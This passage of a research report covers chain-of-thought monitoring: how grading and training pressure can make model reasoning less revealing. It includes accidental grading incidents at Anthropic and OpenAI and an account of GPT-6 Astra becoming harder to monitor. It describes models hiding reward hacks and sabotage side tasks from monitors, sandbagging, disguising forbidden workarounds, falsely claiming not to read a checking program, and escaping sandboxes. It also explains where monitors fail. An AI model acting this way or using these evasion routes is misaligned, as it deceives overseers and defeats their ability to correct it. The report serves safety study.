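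### Repairing only the faults a monitor finds

Developers can avoid training on the monitor's verdicts and use them only to fix training environments, but Korbak and colleagues worry that even this puts evolutionary pressure on the reasoning.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) extends the concern to any decision that relies on a monitor, including the choice of training methods and model architectures. If developers keep whatever produces fewer flags, they may be selecting for misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect. In a joke reprinted by Mowshowitz, the researcher Davidad makes the related point that selection pressure remains even if gradients are blocked so that training can't optimise the chain of thought directly.

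Unlike filtering, however, repairing the loophole also stops silent hacks from earning reward, and one flagged attempt can be enough to find it. Suppose 20 attempts exploit the same loophole, but only two have a chain of thought that mentions it. At the flag rates in the filtering example, the monitor has a more than 99.9% chance of catching at least one of the 20. This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If it consistently misreads one kind of hack, more attempts won't help much.

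The loopholes most likely to survive are therefore those that models almost always exploit without mentioning them, probably because the hack is too simple to need written reasoning. Later models trained in the same environments would be rewarded mainly for these hacks. They would learn to hack without comment, but not necessarily to leave out reasoning they would otherwise have written.

So far there is little evidence that this pressure matters in practice. Baker and colleagues, quoted by Mowshowitz, called it "very slight" and had found no empirical sign of it. The *Roadmap* gives an argument but no measurements. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* offers some reassurance from ordinary machine learning, where developers routinely use validation scores to decide what to try next. They can overfit to those scores, but in practice this causes far less trouble than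 training on them directly.

Developers could test for the effect by auditing a random sample of training environments without using the chain of thought. If the monitor missed a larger share of the loopholes with each new generation of models, the cause could be selection through repairs, or it could be that newer models need less written reasoning to hack. To distinguish between these, the audit would have to run the same older model in the repaired environments.

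## Accidental grading of reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the chain of thought away from the graders that set rewards during RL. Both have discovered that some graders had access to it anyway, including in the training of models they had already released. These mistakes tested the precaution at a scale few researchers could afford, but they make poor experiments because in most cases nobody trained the same model without the mistake for comparison.

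### What happened at Anthropic

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents. The earliest involved Claude Opus 4, whose graders had access to its reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided how important it was to prevent this. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to Opus 4.5's system card, which reports the model's testing, to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

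Anthropic reported in the system card for its next model, Opus 4.6, that a technical error had caused the model's reasoning to count toward its reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes came disproportionately late in training. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

Anthropic reported a much larger error in training Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the code that computes rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's RL episodes. The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic had trained several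 models before noticing it. It also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported accidental supervision of the reasoning, in roughly 0.1% of episodes.

### When access becomes pressure

A grader can receive a model's reasoning without putting training pressure on it. For example, if a program receives a whole attempt at the Roman-numeral task but only runs the code, the reasoning doesn't affect the score.

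One reader, commenting on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, argues that Anthropic's 8% error was harmless. In this reader's view, the model's thoughts shouldn't matter because a grader can check whether the model has completed an office task. Another commenter replies that a learned grader often works from a list of criteria that includes the developer's rules of conduct, which a stated plan to cheat would violate. Even a grader that should judge only whether the task is complete might mark down an attempt in which the model admits to taking a shortcut.

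The reply seems right for at least some of the episodes. Anthropic says that the graders with access to the chain of thought sometimes included preference models, which learn to predict which of several responses a judge would prefer. It accepts that this supervised the chain of thought to some extent, and says it doesn't know whether this significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

The share of episodes affected is therefore a poor measure of how serious an error is. Redwood Research thinks the first error in Opus 4.6 could plausibly have changed the model's behaviour, even though it affected a far smaller share of episodes than one that affected 8%. It occurred only where users asked for misuse-related reports, and reasoning about those requests probably contained far more that a grader would dislike than reasoning about a spreadsheet. It also came late in training, so there was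 less training left that might have undone its effects.

### Looking for damage in the Claude models

Opus 4.6 showed some worrying signs in SHADE-Arena, a test of secret sabotage in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time. Opus 4.6 evaded the monitor in 18% of attempts, significantly more than earlier models. With its reasoning turned off, it evaded the monitor in 16% of attempts, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. So its stealth improved only when it had a chain of thought, which could have revealed the side task to the monitor.

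One would expect this pattern if training had taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning. Anthropic suggested two other causes in the system card, which mentions only the smaller error. Opus 4.6 had learned to reason partly by imitating earlier Claude models, and it sometimes wrote text resembling its private reasoning in its answers, where graders could legitimately score it. The measurement was also unreliable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mentions that Anthropic later found methodological problems in the SHADE-Arena experiments, and that Opus 4.6 is probably less stealthy than reported.

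Before Anthropic disclosed the larger error, METR also noticed that Opus 4.6's reasoning often excused incomplete work, for instance by calling a flawed solution "directionally correct". METR saw this as some evidence that the model tended to obscure what was happening from a monitor, and asked for deeper study of obfuscated reasoning. A preference model that read the reasoning could have encouraged such excuses, but so could ordinary training to write reassuring answers.

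Models showed little sign of becoming easier to monitor after Anthropic mostly eliminated the 8% error, which suggests that the error had not done a lot of damage. Exposure fell from 7.8% for Opus 4.7 to 0.1% for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that the two models evaded monitors at similar rates. On OpenAI's process tests, Opus 4.8 scored about the same as other recent Claude models.

CoT controllability peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, fell with Opus 4.7, and was among the lowest of all tested models with Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.7 had nearly as much exposure as Mythos Preview, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

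None of these comparisons can show that the 8% error did no harm. The models differ in many other ways, and a later Claude model that learns to reason from an affected model's transcripts may inherit any damage without being exposed to the error itself. The process tests are also poorly suited to the question, because they use hard mathematics and physics problems, where a model benefits from writing down its working. A grader that reads the reasoning is more likely to suppress remarks that the model doesn't need. Anthropic also tried OpenAI's intervention tests, but the interventions changed the models' behaviour too little to be informative.

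### OpenAI's reassurance

OpenAI found its own mistakes after it built a system that automatically detects when training uses the chain of thought and ran it on past training. Graders had seen the reasoning during part of the RL for several recent models. This was unexpected because Redwood Research, in its post on the Anthropic incidents, had praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this problem.

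Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's case that the accidental grading did little harm. OpenAI had shown Redwood an early draft of its findings. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI relied mainly on two pieces of evidence.

OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable effect. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score from its 2025 suite, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for a sister model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the score, but did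 not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research accepts that a large effect would have shown up, but argues that a small one could have gone undetected in both checks. For example, if two graders without access to the reasoning disagreed on 3% of attempts just because their prompts differed, the comparison might not reveal that access flipped another 1% of scores. Redwood would have liked to see the average difference in reward between graders with and without access, divided by the normal variation in reward. This is a better measure because disagreements caused by prompt wording should mostly cancel out in the average, while penalties for admissions all lower the reward.

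Detecting a rare effect would take a lot of data, even using the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, one grader gives 0 and the other gives 1 on a random 3% of attempts, and access to the reasoning lowers the average score by 0.001. The difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 per attempt. OpenAI would have to score about 120,000 attempts both with and without the reasoning for the shift to be twice its standard error.

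### How a rare admission could disappear

Redwood Research illustrates the problem with the example of a model that has misaligned, power-seeking goals and mentions them in its reasoning in 0.1% of the affected attempts. The grader lowers the reward in those attempts and ignores the reasoning in all others. During RL, the model learns to stop mentioning its goals. The rest of its reasoning hardly changes, so the monitorability score stays the same.

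In this scenario, the grader would penalise 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in every million. Redwood gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 150 in a million, which is ten times too high, and uses the same figure to argue that the remaining pressure might still be large. The correct figure weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because the total number of penalties depends on how much RL OpenAI did, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If an average attempt took 10,000 tokens, there would have been a billion attempts, and the grader would have penalised 15,000 of them for revealing the model's goals.

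The scale matters because weak pressure in a consistent direction adds up. As a rough rule, Redwood assumes that if the reasoning changes the reward by one ten-thousandth of the reward's usual variation, training on N attempts affects the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts where the reward depended only on the reasoning. The rule follows from the simplest form of RL with small updates. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it, but expects that training teams at the leading companies know more.

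Over many attempts, random variation adds up more slowly than a consistent effect. Suppose the reasoning shifts the reward by 0.0001 per attempt, while unrelated factors move it up or down by about 1. Over 10,000 attempts, the consistent shifts add up to 1 and the random ones typically to about 100, which hides the pressure on the reasoning. Over a billion attempts, the consistent shifts add up to 100,000 and the random ones to only about 32,000. A small experiment can therefore show no effect from a grader that would change a model's reasoning in a much longer run.

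OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons, which may have been good. If a model mentions such goals in one attempt in a thousand, a search of 3,000 random transcripts has a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and OpenAI has presumably searched many more. The search would have to include transcripts from early in training, before the model learned not to mention these goals. Remarks less striking than a plan to seize power might also have disappeared without anyone noticing.

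### Redwood's verdict

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern that news of the mistake would otherwise have raised about deploying the affected models. It gives a chance of about 3%, marked with a question mark, that the training led the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning.

Even in the bad case, monitoring might still work. A model that no longer writes about its goals would probably still have to write out a plan for a complicated harmful action, and a monitor could catch it then. But developers would lose the earlier warning that something was wrong with the model. They might release it believing it is aligned, miss small misdeeds that need no written planning, and use its outputs to train successors that have the same faults.

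Redwood's verdict also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds the post very reasonable if the missing information favours OpenAI, somewhat weaker on the provided evidence alone, and "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspects that OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure people. After seeing a draft of the review, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood says it would like to do more such reviews for AI companies.

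### How much pressure is too much

A developer that discovers it has accidentally graded reasoning would like to compare the mistake with a known safe limit. OpenAI tried to provide one by deliberately grading the reasoning in several smaller experiments and looking for changes. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than OpenAI had accidentally graded for any released model. The properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change much. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for those properties.

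An amount of pressure that is safe for one property may not be safe for another. A passing mention of a model's goals takes one sentence and probably helps with nothing, so the model can drop it without losing any other reward, whereas a confident tone runs through the whole chain of thought and may help the model reach an answer. Redwood expects different properties to respond to pressure at different speeds, and would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments with rare remarks about misaligned tendencies.

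Such an experiment could start with a model that is known to make a harmless but distinctive remark in, say, one attempt in a thousand. Researchers would train several copies, each with a grader that penalises the remark in 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the attempts where it occurs, and measure how quickly it disappears. That would test whether pressure accumulates in proportion to the number of penalties, at least for that model and that remark. If the remark survived many thousands of penalties, Redwood's scenario would look much less likely. If it vanished after a few hundred, developers would have to treat even the 0.01% errors as serious.

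The strength of the penalty matters as much as its frequency. In Google's small training run, direct pressure more than tripled the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned. The accidental graders at OpenAI mostly ignored the reasoning, so the number of exposed attempts overstates the pressure on it. Redwood Research also suspects that other influences on the reasoning, such as spillover from graded answers, matter more than mistakes this small. No one yet knows how many chains of thought can be graded safely.

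### Testing graders with altered reasoning

Finding out whether a grader's rewards depend on the chain of thought is much easier than finding out how the grader has affected the model. To check for this dependence, Redwood Research proposes taking random attempts from training, changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes.

For the Roman-numeral task, an auditor could take an attempt with honest code and insert the line about returning only the three tested values. The code is unchanged, so the score should stay the same. A learned grader may give slightly different scores to identical inputs, so the auditor should score both versions several times and look for a difference larger than this variation. If the altered version consistently scores lower, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

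An audit that only rephrases a few sentences of the reasoning would miss a grader that ignores most of the reasoning but lowers the score for admissions. The auditor should therefore insert the kinds of remarks that matter most for monitoring, and compare their effect on the score with that of harmless remarks that are equally out of place, since a grader might lower the score for any sentence that doesn't fit.

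This would allow OpenAI to test an important part of Redwood's scenario directly. It could add a remark about power-seeking goals to a few hundred attempts, without waiting for a model to produce one, and give them to the affected grader. If the scores never fell, the grader could hardly have taught the model to suppress the remark.

A simpler audit checks whether the exact input to each grader contains the chain of thought. Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed Anthropic's 8% error if the reviewer knew what to look for. If a share p of episodes is exposed, the chance that n random samples include at least one exposed episode is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

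| Share of episodes exposed | Incident of about this size | Chance that 100 samples catch it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | Opus 4.8 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | First error in Opus 4.6 | 1% | about 30,000 |

An audit that looks for score changes needs more samples if the grader reacts only occasionally. If the grader reacted to one in ten altered chains of thought, the auditor would need about 370 samples instead of 36 to detect the 8% error with the same confidence.

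Checking 30,000 inputs requires software, though a person can read 36 in an afternoon. Redwood describes its account of what went wrong at Anthropic as wild speculation. It suspects that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the 8% error should have taken a few hours of work, and that one person would have needed a couple of weeks to set up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training.

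Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find this kind of fault. Whether a grader receives the reasoning usually depends on the environment's code, so a developer could test every environment once before adding it to the training mix, even if it will supply few episodes. A commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* points out that software companies routinely run such automatic tests before they deploy anything. Finding the first error in Opus 4.6 would take about 30,000 random samples, but if it came from a single environment for misuse-related reports, one test of that environment could have been enough.

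## Grading only answers and actions

Even if no grader ever receives a chain of thought, training can make the reasoning less revealing, because RL changes the reasoning and the answer together. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that grading answers can affect the reasoning.

### How a grade for the answer reaches the reasoning

Grading only answers and actions can still affect the chain of thought, partly because the same weights produce all of them. A model that learns not to mention shortcuts in its final messages may also leave them out of its chain of thought.

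Grading only answers and actions can also change the reasoning, because the reasoning comes first and influences the answer. A model that has just written that it will return three stored values is more likely to mention this in its final message and lose points. Attempts that leave that sentence out of the reasoning therefore score better on average, and RL reinforces everything in them, including the reasoning.

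Suppose every attempt at the Roman numerals task uses the three-entry table and earns 1 for passing the tests, but the grader deducts 0.5 if the model admits the shortcut in its final message. The model admits it 80% of the time after reasoning that mentions the shortcut and 10% of the time after reasoning that doesn't. The average rewards are then 0.60 and 0.95, so training favors reasoning that omits the shortcut, even though the grader never sees the reasoning. This pressure weakens as the model learns to keep admissions out of its final messages regardless of its reasoning. If the two rates fall to 20% and 2%, the average rewards are 0.90 and 0.99. But if the model has already stopped mentioning the shortcut in its reasoning by then, the reward gives it no incentive to start again.

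The two routes correspond to two terms in the training update. In the simplest form of RL, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to

(T + P) × (∇ log p(c) + ∇ log p(a | c)).

Here T is the task score, P is the penalty for how the answer looks, c is the chain of thought and a is the answer. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that most increases what follows it. The product of P and ∇ log p(c) makes reasoning more likely if the answers after it tend to receive small penalties. The product of P and ∇ log p(a | c) should change only the answer, but it can also change the reasoning because the same weights produce both.

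If the grader only runs tests, P is zero, so both products are zero. This kind of spillover therefore requires a grader that scores how answers look. That may be why Xiong and colleagues mostly saw monitorability rise early in training when they rewarded only correct answers and proper format.

Even in small models with simple graders, the effect of leaving the reasoning ungraded depended on the training tasks. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions made it much harder to monitor on tests of code and sandbagging. Tasks that required following precise instructions improved monitorability most. Adding 600 steps of such tasks after general training raised the highest monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for a smaller model. Training on very hard problems brought almost no gain.

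### Spillover in small experiments

The researchers who described the two routes saw spillover first in experiments with Qwen3-4B on text puzzles. In one puzzle, the model read which objects set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would. They penalised the word "detector" in the answer. The word also became rarer in the chain of thought, and in some runs it disappeared.

Losing one word doesn't make reasoning misleading, since the model can reason just as well about "the machine". In another experiment, closer to the real worry, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had altered the stored answer, so an honest solution always failed. The model could pass only by reading the stored answer or changing the program.

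The stored answer was labelled "ground truth", and the researchers penalised the model for using that phrase in its output. The phrase almost vanished from its reasoning too, but the model kept reading the stored answer and passed as often as before. The researchers then replaced this penalty with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which penalised any mention of reading the checking program. The judge couldn't see the chain of thought or the commands, but the model still came to mention the program less in both its explanations and its reasoning. In most attempts, it claimed in its explanation that it couldn't read the program while issuing a command that read it.

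The pass rate was 11 percentage points lower with the judge's penalty than without it, so the penalty seemed to reduce performance somewhat. But in a run four times as long, the pass rate reached 87%, compared with an average of about 83% in the shorter runs, and the reasoning hardly ever mentioned the program. The loss in performance may therefore shrink with more training.

The researchers got spillover from the first phrases they tried to ban, but the model was small and the cheat took a single command, so the model had little need to plan in writing. A monitor that read the commands would also have caught the cheating immediately. The experiments show that signs of cheating can disappear from a model's reasoning even when the developer doesn't grade that reasoning, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

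### Separating the answer's grade from the reasoning

To stop habits spreading through shared weights, a developer can train two models, as Kokotajlo proposed: one that writes only the reasoning (the "mind") and one that writes only the answer (the "face"). In the detector puzzle, a simplified version of this method sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but the results varied greatly between runs.

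Splitting the model doesn't close the other route if the mind is still trained on the full reward. In the Roman-numeral example, reasoning without the admission would still get 0.95, and reasoning with it 0.60. The developer can instead apply P only when updating the answer, not the reasoning. Both kinds of reasoning then get 1, because both lead to code that passes the tests. This change alone leaves the weights shared, so a careful developer might also want to split the model.

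*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tests two mitigations, one for each route, and reports that they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. This is encouraging because developers would be less likely to adopt mitigations that reduced performance.

Both have practical drawbacks, though. Two models cost more to train and run than one. Leaving P out of the reasoning's update works only if the developer can separate the task score from the penalty for appearance. This is easy for code with tests. For an essay or medical advice, a learned grader usually gives one score, and how the answer looks to that grader is a large part of the task. Withholding that score from the reasoning's update would also stop the model from learning how to reason toward better essays.

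### A penalty for straying from the starting model

Spillover can also occur when the grader only runs tests, if training includes a KL penalty. Developers often add this penalty to keep the model's output readable and stop the model from changing too much from its starting point. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that the penalty can leave a model writing dishonest code after innocent reasoning.

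In one study, researchers trained open models with 32 billion parameters on coding problems, fewer than 2% of which the models could solve. The prompt described three ways to cheat on the tests and asked the models not to use them, but training rewarded them for passing the tests, and they learned to cheat anyway. Across three pairs of runs with Olmo 3, the model trained without a KL penalty tended to discuss the cheating in its reasoning. With the penalty, its reasoning matched its code much less often. Qwen 2.5 often cheated without saying so even without the penalty, and almost always cheated without saying so with it.

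The penalty works like a small reward for each token that the starting model would also have written. A starting model that has been asked not to cheat rarely writes a plan to cheat. Suppose the trained model writes such a plan half of the time, while the starting model would write it once in a million attempts. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those rates is about 13, so with the institute's penalty weight of 0.02, writing the plan reduces the model's reward by about 0.26 points. The penalty for an innocent sentence that both models would write is almost zero.

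A model loses nothing by dropping the plan if it can still cheat without it, but otherwise it fails the tests and loses far more than 0.26 points. The institute therefore expects the mismatch only when a model can find the exploit without written reasoning. This may be common, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always identify the exploits without reasoning when the researchers gave them tasks with known exploits.

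In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a strong KL penalty kept models honest. This is compatible with the institute's results, because the penalty pulls a model towards its starting behaviour. Cundy and Gleave's model started out honest, and the penalty outweighed the reward for lying. In the institute's experiments, the penalty was too weak to offset the reward for cheating. The penalty there made up only about 2–3% of the training loss, but that was enough to change reasoning that didn't raise the score.

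Applying the penalty to the code but not the reasoning roughly halved the rate of mismatches between them. The remaining mismatches may come from the same kind of spillover through shared weights, though the experiment didn't test that. A developer could also reward reasoning that matches the code, which is one of several ways to train a model to reveal more.

The institute calls these findings preliminary. The same three exploits worked on every problem, which made them unusually easy to learn, and a language model judged whether the reasoning described the cheating. The researchers don't know whether leading companies use KL penalties, though the published recipes for DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese models, include one or something very similar. A company that says it doesn't optimise its chains of thought should arguably say whether it uses a KL penalty, since the penalty acts on every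 token of the reasoning.

The models that reasoned openly about cheating, and so were easier to monitor, also behaved worse on other tests of misalignment than the models that cheated silently. One possible reason is that a model that writes about cheating learns a general willingness to cheat, while a model that cheats silently learns only the specific trick.

### GPT-6 Astra's control over its reasoning

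OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, including its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant pressure on the chain of thought came from grading it directly. If so, Astra is the most important case so far of a model becoming harder to monitor under a policy designed to prevent that.

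The clearest change is in CoT controllability, which OpenAI measures with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding words that would normally come up in solving the problem. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

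Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so a model can score better just by writing less. To allow for this, the system card compares models at similar lengths. The table shows the results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, along with two tests that AISI ran on the two newer models.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, similar lengths) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
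| Follows an instruction about its reasoning (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved without written reasoning (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row gives the time a person would need for problems the model solves half the time. AISI's later report puts Astra's figure at about 40 minutes. AISI also warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its score too high.

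A controllability test is partly a test of how much a model can do without written reasoning, as one of the card's examples shows. OpenAI asked three models which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse", and told them to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol debated the instruction and then discussed the answer anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. To do this, it had to control what it wrote and also recall the official's name without writing anything about him.

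Hiding something when instructed to is different from choosing to hide it. OpenAI calls controllability an early warning because the ideal test would use a model with its own reasons to evade a monitor. 凤凰网 reports the same limit in AISI's December findings. Recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, but they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

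### What monitors can still see

OpenAI also ran its monitorability suite on Astra without encouraging it to hide anything. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were often short or empty and left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap mostly closed.

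It didn't close in two environments. One tests whether a patient's opinion sways the model's answer to a health question, and the other concerns destructive actions. In both, the researchers' change to the situation shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. In a third environment, where the coding tasks can't be done honestly, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup. GPT-5.6 Sol more often said plainly that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment, but the wording is harder to interpret and is consistent with a rise in motivated reasoning.

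Monitors that read only actions and answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor. In some environments this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers mentioned more of what had influenced them. But in a sabotage test, the monitor did better because Astra hid its work less skilfully. A monitor that read the reasoning as well did worse with Astra at most lengths, so the gains from clearer actions didn't make up for the information lost from the reasoning.

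Access to actions mattered most when OpenAI told Astra to misbehave in secret. Monitors that read only the reasoning missed many cases that they would have caught with GPT-5.6 Sol. A specialised monitor that could also read the actions almost always caught Astra in the main sabotage test. OpenAI's production system, which has to decide how urgent each case is, performed less well and sometimes gave serious cases too low a priority.

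Sandbagging was the main exception, because a deliberately wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra both to underperform and to hide it, monitors missed most cases. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this on its own. The loss of candid reasoning matters most for sandbagging, because the chain of thought is the only obvious place where the intention could show.

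Astra also wrote less when it learned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. In that experiment, OpenAI had instructed it to attack a decoy system but had not asked it to hide anything. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention a monitor, but substantially fewer when it did. A monitor that could also read the actions caught them all in both cases.

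Astra couldn't hide work that needed long written reasoning. OpenAI gave it secret side tasks, which were mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always found the working. This monitor had an easier job than most, since it knew what kind of side task to look for. A harmful plan might also need reasoning that looks harmless by itself, such as working out how a company's access system is organised. Even so, the result suggests that a model's reasoning can still be monitored when the model has to write it out to complete a task. Fewer tasks meet that condition as models get better at working without text.

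Claude Mythos 5.2's escapes from AISI's weakest sandbox showed that reading actions isn't a complete substitute either. 凤凰网 reports that this version had its safeguards off and refused to try in 64% of all test runs, so its 45% escape rate when it did try is about 16% of all runs. The newest model AISI tested, which it identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which resembles what OpenAI found with reasoning.

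### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI says it is still investigating, but it is fairly confident that direct grading wasn't to blame and quite confident that architecture changes didn't cause the rise in controllability. It found that controllability increased over Astra's RL training, and that the increase correlates with a better ability to act without written reasoning. On this view, monitorability fell mainly because the model became more capable.

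That would be a discouraging explanation, since developers don't plan to stop making models more capable. But the correlation doesn't rule out other causes. The time span of problems that the model could solve without writing grew more than eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, or slightly more than three doublings. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that the time span for mathematics problems had been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the increase would have taken about 28 months. The two measurements used different problems, and contamination may have inflated Astra's result, but such a large jump in one generation still needs a more specific explanation than steady progress.

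The effect of RL on controllability also seems to have changed. In the March study by OpenAI, the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics. Astra's controllability rose. One possible reason is that mathematics training never rewards a model for following unusual instructions, whereas training for a general-purpose agent does so constantly. A model that gets better at following instructions about its answers may also get better at following instructions about its reasoning. If so, the instruction-following tasks that made Xiong's small models easier to monitor could make larger models harder to monitor.

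#### Supervised text in the middle of reasoning

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a cause closer to spillover. Early reasoning models wrote a chain of thought and then an answer, so developers could easily grade only the answer. A modern agent reasons, calls a tool, writes to a colleague or another agent, reads the reply and reasons again. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and Pachocki says this blurs the boundary they are trying to preserve between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning.

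Both routes for spillover should be stronger in such an agent. It switches between graded and ungraded text many times in one task, so it has more chances to carry a habit from one to the other. Each stretch of reasoning also influences the graded messages after it, so reasoning that leads to acceptable messages gets reinforced. OpenAI's assurance about direct grading doesn't cover either route. The system card credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in how OpenAI grades models during RL. Those changes may well have been worthwhile, but stricter grading of answers and actions could put more indirect pressure on the reasoning.

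One of the card's results counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which Astra learned to hide influences in its answers and then carried the habit into its reasoning. If that were so, both should have disclosed less. On the health questions, Astra's answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, while its reasoning revealed less about that opinion. Perhaps the model now leaves the acknowledgement for the answer, where graders can reward it, or the reasoning may have changed for a different reason. A reduced need to reason also explains the empty chains of thought better than spillover does, at least on easy tasks.

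OpenAI could test Pachocki's explanation by training two identical copies of a smaller model on the same tasks. A program alone would grade the first copy's work, while a learned grader would also score the second copy's messages. If the second copy's reasoning became less candid than the first's when compared at equal lengths, supervising the messages would be the likely cause. If both copies changed equally, OpenAI would have to look for another cause.

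#### Habits inherited from other models

In a November 2026 study, Pachocki and colleagues found that training on another model's text can also increase a model's ability to control its reasoning, as RL can. They used this controllability and unwritten reasoning as stand-ins for monitorability. They call both stand-ins imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

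Developers often train a new model on examples written by an older one, so the new model learns to imitate the older one's reasoning before its own RL begins. If RL taught the older model to write tersely, describe shortcuts in mild terms or follow instructions about its thoughts, the new model may start with the same habits. A developer could follow a strict rule against grading the reasoning in every generation and still pass on the effects of spillover or of accidental grading of the reasoning.

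A developer that checked only its latest training run would miss this. It would also need to know which models wrote the examples and how it had trained those models. It could also train two copies of a small model, one on reasoning the older model wrote before its RL and one on reasoning it wrote afterward, and compare how well the copies control their own reasoning.

#### Architecture and better prediction

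A change in Astra's architecture drew the most public attention. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through some of the same layers more than once before writing a token. Looping lets a model do more consecutive steps of computation without writing text, which directly weakens the reason hard tasks need a chain of thought.

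Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, looping adds far less hidden computation than critics first feared. It could still contribute to the jump in unwritten reasoning, because a few more steps may be enough for a model to start solving many short tasks without writing out its reasoning. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability, since control and unwritten reasoning are separate abilities, though their tests overlap.

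Better pretraining may matter more than looping. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover collected evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reliably do more without written reasoning after later training. This happens without any grading. The pressure on the reasoning stays the same, but even weak pressure can remove it more easily because the model relies on it less.

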